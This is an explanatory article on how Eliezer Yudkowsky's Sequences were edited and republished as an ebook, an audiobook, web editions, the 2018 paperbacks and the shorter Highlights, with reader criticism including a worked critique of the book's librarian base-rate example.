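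Bensinger also accepted most of the complaints about jargon. In "Burdensome Details", an essay about how adding details to a story makes it more convincing but less probable, Yudkowsky remarks that absurdity is "the log probability, so you can add it". One reader didn't understand this remark and found that the essay worked well without it, but feared that other people would give up. Bensinger liked the idea of moving such asides to footnotes. He had also started a glossary on LessWrong's wiki and invited readers to expand it, but this left newcomers dependent on volunteers and a separate web page for definitions.

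Bensinger conceded less on religious belief, which Yudkowsky uses as a standard example of error from early in Book I. The reader who had wanted to buy copies was thinking of a relative about to start high school, whose family was so religious that they would probably keep the book from her. Bensinger replied that treating religion as an obvious case of false doctrine was "so thoroughly baked into the Sequences" that removing it would require an entirely new book. He agreed it would be nice to ease readers into the subject, but he had preferred to reach lively, accessible examples quickly. One idea for a later edition was to let people start with Book II, so that they would get further before meeting so much criticism of religion.

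Putting the essays against religion at the front seems to be the weakest part of the new order. The essays were old, but MIRI chose where to put them, and a religious reader who stops there never reaches the advice on how to change one's mind. The book also kept "Bayesian Judo", which a commenter had wanted to remove in 2013. Another reader complained that it made Yudkowsky look good only to people who already supported him.

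That reader also thought the text felt "neutered". In one example, Yudkowsky's original had someone who might "mess around with Wulky's teenage daughter", while in the ebook the person merely insults Wulky. The reader found the new wording vague and weak, but admitted that this might come from remembering the original so well. Bensinger did not reply to this criticism. The change fits Yudkowsky's wish to be more courteous, but neither man gave that as the reason. Before the release, someone else had been disappointed for the opposite reason, because friends who accepted the arguments still found many of the examples needlessly offensive.

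Several people wanted a much shorter book. Bensinger thought that cutting 1,800 pages to 300 would take so much rewriting that a new handbook loosely based on the Sequences might be better. He hoped that Book I, published on its own, would serve some of the same purpose. Others questioned whether the book needed to suit everyone, and one pointed out that the Harry Potter novel was already an accessible version.

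The economist James D. Miller reviewed the book for a wider audience in *Rifts in Rationality*. He praised its explanation of how to weigh evidence, though he admitted that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, remained mysterious to him afterwards. He thought the material could improve people's general reasoning and that schools could teach it, but he would not recommend the book to teachers because it was too complex for all but the most advanced students, and in some places its attacks on religion might get a teacher into trouble. He also noted that many of the insights came from economics, psychology and decision theory.

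Miller had given money to MIRI and spoken at one of its events, both of which he disclosed, and he had written one of the guest posts in the debate with Hanson. These ties make his reservations more telling than his praise. He devoted much of the review to Yudkowsky's fears about AI and raised Hanson's main objection that innovation is usually slow and collaborative, so a single very clever machine might not outpace the rest of the world.

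One person who listened to the whole audiobook left a long note of thanks under the release post. The listener reported no major change of mind, but had noticed the effect of hearing someone mention many-worlds and cryonics for hours as if they were normal. The listener had already accepted the arguments but still needed "the extra nagging". Years later, the same person, the kind of reader Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2008, reported working in AI safety but did not say how much the book had contributed.

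## Audio, web, paperback and short versions since 2015

Castify, a start-up that hired professional readers to record blogs, began selling recordings of the Sequences more than two years before MIRI released the ebook. Louie (2012) announced the partnership in *LessWrong podcasts* in December 2012. Castify started with all 29 posts of "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions" for $4.99, partly to find out how many people would listen. It called the purchase a subscription and limited how long buyers could download the files. One reader pointed out that the word "subscribe" made people compare the price with Spotify's, but that five dollars sounded like a bargain for 29 professionally read articles they could keep. Castify soon dropped both the word and the limit.

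Castify had auditioned people from LessWrong, but rick from castify told a volunteer that a professional voice made a big difference. Paying a professional led to an argument about money. Some readers wanted the recordings released under a free licence so that people who had never heard of LessWrong might find them. Castify replied in the comments on *New Sequences and General Update From Castify* that it could not afford to produce the audio for nothing. A reader then suggested that Castify name a total price and let LessWrong's users raise the money.

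When Castify took on the whole book, it used Kickstarter to sell copies in advance. In *Kickstarting the audio version of the upcoming book "The Sequences"*, rick from castify estimated that the book would take more than 35 hours to read aloud and said the company did not want to be left with a large production cost and no revenue. The finished recording ran over 51 hours in three volumes, according to *Audio version of Rationality*. The narrator, George Thomas, skipped five essays in the second volume because they had too much mathematics to make good listening.

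Audible now sells the audiobook of *Rationality* for $29.95 and lists Robert DeRoeck and Aaron Silverbook as narrators alongside Thomas. MIRI also publishes a free podcast under the same kind of licence as the ebook, much as the readers who argued with Castify had wanted. The podcast, also called *Rationality*, has 342 episodes, most of them six to eleven minutes long. It is close to complete, since the ebook has 345 pieces, counting the preface and introductions.

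In places the narrators' wording is closer to the original posts than to the ebook, most likely because Castify had already recorded several series from the blog and reused some of those readings. The narrators may also have worked from an unfinished text. The podcast's last twenty episodes are dated March 15 and 16, 2015, only days after the ebook came out. If those dates are right, Castify must have recorded much of the book while MIRI was still editing it.

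Castify seems to have closed. A later commenter on *LessWrong podcasts* noticed it was gone and asked whether the Sequences still existed in audio anywhere. Two readers called Walter and James made a separate chapter-by-chapter podcast, also called *Rationality*, but ended it because they had become worried about the rationality community's politics.

### Web versions

Said Achmiz, a LessWrong user, turned the 2015 ebook into a website, Read the Sequences. MIRI's licence allowed this without special permission. According to *About this Site*, readers can download the whole site for offline use, and it includes a reformatted version of the glossary that Bensinger had started on LessWrong's wiki. One early visitor liked the site but complained that, after the preface, a newcomer had to scroll past long lists of links and click several times to reach Yudkowsky's first essay.

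LessWrong also has its own copy of the book, which it recommends to all users. The team that relaunched the site in the late 2010s wanted to make the essays easy to read in order, because most of the good contributors from earlier years whom it interviewed had spent months reading the Sequences before writing a first comment. The team took this as a sign that reading the essays from front to back did people good. Another user objected that patient people might be more likely both to finish a very long book and to write good posts. Interviews with successful contributors can't separate these explanations, since they leave out everyone who read the essays and never posted.

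### The 2018 paperbacks

MIRI was planning a printed version before the ebook came out. While Castify was raising money, someone working on the ebook said in the comments that a paper version would come after readers had found the remaining errors, because MIRI could reissue a file more easily than a printed book. Bensinger then promised six volumes. They took much longer and needed more rewriting than he expected.

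The first two volumes came out in December 2018. MIRI's *Announcing a new edition of "Rationality"* listed *Map and Territory* at $6.50 and *How to Actually Change Your Mind* at $8, with pay-what-you-want ebooks of both. *Map and Territory* was still the standard place to start, but MIRI had tried to make the second volume work as a starting point too. Bensinger had considered doing this in 2015, when readers worried about how early the criticism of religion came.

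The main change in 2018 was that the editors gave new readers priority. In 2015 they had stayed close to the blog posts, and LessWrong readers had asked for something easier to give to newcomers. MIRI said the book was mostly unchanged, but that the new priority had affected quite a few choices about the text. The largest revision was to "Predictably Wrong", the opening sequence on biases, which MIRI reorganised and rewrote to give beginners a much better experience.

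The editors also removed "Against Doublethink", a sequence about people who try to believe things they know to be false. They kept only its first essay, "Singlethink", and moved it to the sequence "Letting Go". Bensinger said the cut made the second volume shorter, cheaper, less intimidating and better focused. He had said much less about any of the 2015 cuts.

The editors also cut "The Robbers Cave Experiment", the essay about the summer camp study. They still found the study interesting, but thought that the researchers' methods and motives had "turned out to be pretty bad" and that the volume didn't need the essay. Most of their earlier decisions had been about order, length or style rather than whether they trusted the research in an essay.

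Yudkowsky had often put a reference or a joke in a link, which does not work on paper. For the print edition, the editors wrote out the important references and left the minor ones as links in the digital version. Each volume also has a glossary at the back that covers both general terms, such as "a priori" and "deontology", and the community's own vocabulary, so newcomers no longer depend on a separate web page for definitions.

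Readers liked the design. One said that it finally looked like a book and not "a bunch of screenshots from a blog", and another that a badly designed book about science "just screams 'crackpot'". A third warned that good design can also make nonsense look true. Several wanted a hardcover, or even leather, with a synthetic version for vegans, and one thought the low price made the paperbacks look like mass-market novels. MIRI replied that it was selling them roughly at cost so that people could afford to give away dozens of copies.

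### Achmiz's objection to the librarian example

The most careful criticism of the new edition came from Achmiz, who found a gap in the introduction to *Map and Territory*. Readers of the passage must judge whether someone they know only to be shy is more likely to be a librarian or a salesperson. Most people say librarian, which the book calls a mistake because the United States has 75 times as many salespeople. The book uses this as an example of base rate neglect, which means judging by how well a description fits a group while ignoring the group's size.

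Achmiz objected that the size of the groups does not settle the question. The answer also depends on how common shyness is in each group:

shy librarians ÷ shy salespeople = (1 ÷ 75) × (share of librarians who are shy ÷ share of salespeople who are shy)

If librarians are more than 75 times as likely to be shy, "librarian" is the right answer. The book never says that they aren't.

Suppose there are 1,000 librarians and 75,000 salespeople. If half of the librarians and a tenth of the salespeople are shy, there are 500 shy librarians and 7,500 shy salespeople, and the book is right by a wide margin. Shy librarians would outnumber shy salespeople only if fewer than 500 of the salespeople, or less than 0.7 percent, were shy. If every librarian were shy, that threshold would rise only to about 1.3 percent. So the book's answer is almost certainly correct, though its argument leaves out a step.

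Achmiz's second point is stronger. People who answer "librarian" may have taken the base rate into account but underestimated how many salespeople are shy. Someone who thinks that 60 percent of librarians but only half a percent of salespeople are shy could use the base rate properly and still answer "librarian". That person is mistaken about shyness, so the example does not show base rate neglect.

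Achmiz also followed the book's citation to a 2010 psychology textbook by Wayne Weiten, which gives the 75-to-1 ratio without a source. Weiten cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who made the example famous, but they did not compare the numbers of librarians and salespeople in the population. In the experiment they described, the researchers set the proportions themselves. Achmiz then checked the ratio against official employment figures, which give about 95 sales workers for each librarian. That total includes cashiers, so 75 to 1 is plausible.

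Weiten's version describes a man who is also meek, tidy and fond of detail. These traits make "librarian" a better guess, so the book made its answer easier to defend by mentioning only shyness. But a chapter that teaches people to weigh evidence should include the missing step, which would have taken only another sentence or two. The only direct reply to Achmiz was a promise to move the comment to the new text once it was on LessWrong.

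### The four missing volumes

In December 2018 MIRI said that it would release the other four volumes "over the coming months". It has not published any of them. When a reader asked for a date, a member of the LessWrong team answered "maybe sometime in the next year. Or, maybe, never." The team member said that a nice version of the complete series might be worth making, but that many other things were also near the top of the team's list, and that the same seemed true for the people who had originally worked on the project.

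Readers asked again in 2023. One, who claimed to have been the first to request paper books from MIRI, said that an offer to donate thousands of dollars if MIRI finished the series was still open. This reader was disappointed but not surprised, given what was happening in AI. Developments in AI may well explain why the series was unfinished, since AI has always been MIRI's main concern, but the only reason anyone on the publishing side gave was competing priorities.

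In September 2026, almost eight years after releasing the first two volumes, MIRI still promised the rest "over the coming months" on its page for *Rationality*. It refers readers to the older ebook and audiobook in the meantime, so anyone who wants to continue past the second paperback has to switch to the 2015 text, with its hidden links. The parts that had drawn the most complaints, on quantum physics and morality, are in the four volumes that MIRI has not revised.

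The gap also discourages people from buying the two existing volumes. About three years after the release, a reader who had enjoyed LessWrong's other printed books wrote that much of the appeal of those books was having a complete set. The reader did not want to buy the paperbacks without knowing that the rest would match.

### Highlights from the Sequences

Readers had been asking for a much shorter version since before the ebook. By July 2022 the LessWrong team had made one, *Highlights from the Sequences*, by choosing essays instead of condensing them. LessWrong describes it as 50 of the best essays, selected as a quick and accessible introduction, and estimates that it takes eight hours to read. Akash, in *A summary of every "Highlights from the Sequences" post*, summarised 49 of them and seems to have missed "Politics is the Mind-Killer". With that essay added, the six parts are as follows:

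| Part | Essays | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Better on Purpose | 9 | What rationality is and why people should work at it |
| Pitfalls of Human Cognition | 13 | Common ways that reasoning goes wrong |
| The Laws Governing Belief | 11 | Evidence and probability |
| Science Isn't Enough | 4 | The limits of the scientific method |
| Connecting Words to Reality | 8 | Concepts, definitions and being understood |
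| Why We Fight | 5 | Motivation |

The selection has no part on AI, quantum physics, evolution or the nature of morality. AI comes up only in passing, as in "Say Not 'Complexity'", where Yudkowsky warns a colleague against using the word to cover up not knowing how an AI would do something. Three of the four essays on science come from the end of the quantum physics series, in which Yudkowsky used the many-worlds interpretation to argue that scientists can be too slow to accept a good theory. The team kept these general lessons without the physics, which is close to what some readers had asked for while MIRI was planning the ebook.

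Some of the essays in the Highlights are not from the Sequences, although LessWrong calls them top posts "from Eliezer's Sequences". Anna Salamon, a founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, wrote "Humans are not automatically strategic", and Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, wrote "On Caring". Yudkowsky wrote "Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization" and "Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking" in 2018, nine years after finishing the Sequences. The team also replaced an old essay on Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, with a newer guide because Yudkowsky considered the original obsolete.

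In *Curating "The Epistemic Sequences" (list v.0.1)* (2022), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had worked with MIRI, thought that the team had mixed two kinds of advice that deserve different amounts of trust. He argued that Yudkowsky's advice on forming true beliefs rests on logic, probability, statistics and causal inference, which people have tested in many fields, while his advice on how to behave rests on ethics, game theory and decision theory, which are much less settled. Critch considered some of the advice on behavior harmful, at worst inspiring "toxic relationships and civilizational disintegration", but chose not to argue the point there.

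Critch's own list left out only six of the essays. One was "Local Validity", because its claims about how people cooperate come from game theory, and another was "Tsuyoku Naritai!", which urges readers to want to become stronger. Critch marked several more as nearly removed. "Something to Protect", about needing a cause that matters more than rationality, stayed because many people find it motivating, although by Critch's standard it probably should have been removed. The two kinds of advice seem hard to separate because Yudkowsky usually gives both in the same essay.

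A member of the LessWrong team replied that they and their colleague Ruby Bloom had already heard some of this criticism. They had deliberately included essays on belief, action and motivation because all three seemed an important part of reading the Sequences. They had also limited themselves to 50 essays and so had probably left out things that belonged in a textbook on belief. They suggested that anyone making such a textbook start from the full book. Another commenter found the idea of purifying the Sequences boring and would have preferred to publish them alongside critiques and responses. Someone else had stopped recommending the Sequences and thought Yudkowsky had been far too credulous about the psychology of the time. The Robbers Cave essay suggests that this complaint had some basis.

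The Highlights have since become LessWrong's usual starting point. *New User's Guide to LessWrong* lists them alongside the roughly 700 original posts and the 2015 book. It gives the book's length as about 400 posts, but the book has 338 essays by Yudkowsky. In July 2025 a weekly reading group at Lighthaven, the LessWrong team's conference centre in Berkeley, was still roughly working through the Highlights, according to *Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group 42 (Tuesday 7/15)*. The team also printed the Highlights at some point, and a reader commenting on *Book Launch*, which is about a different set of books, asked for the printed version to come back.

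### LessWrong's boxed sets

That launch was for one of LessWrong's boxed sets, which are easy to confuse with the Sequences. The first, *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, appeared in December 2020, two years after MIRI's similarly titled *Map and Territory*, but all its essays dated from 2018, according to Ben Pace in *The LessWrong 2018 Book is Available for Pre-order*. LessWrong's users had reviewed more than 2,000 posts from that year and voted on the best, and the set contains 41 of the top-voted essays in five pocket-sized books. Most are by other people, such as Scott Alexander and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky wrote seven of the pieces, including the two from 2018 that the team later put in the Highlights.

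The team had considered putting the year in the title, but test readers then assumed the essays were out of date or that they would have to buy the sets in order. Some commenters thought leaving out the year was misleading, because a buyer might expect the best essays in LessWrong's whole history. The team released two more sets, *The Engines of Cognition* and *The Carving of Reality*. In 2024 it gave the top 50 posts from each yearly review a permanent web page. *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) describes the page as six "books", although these exist only on the site.
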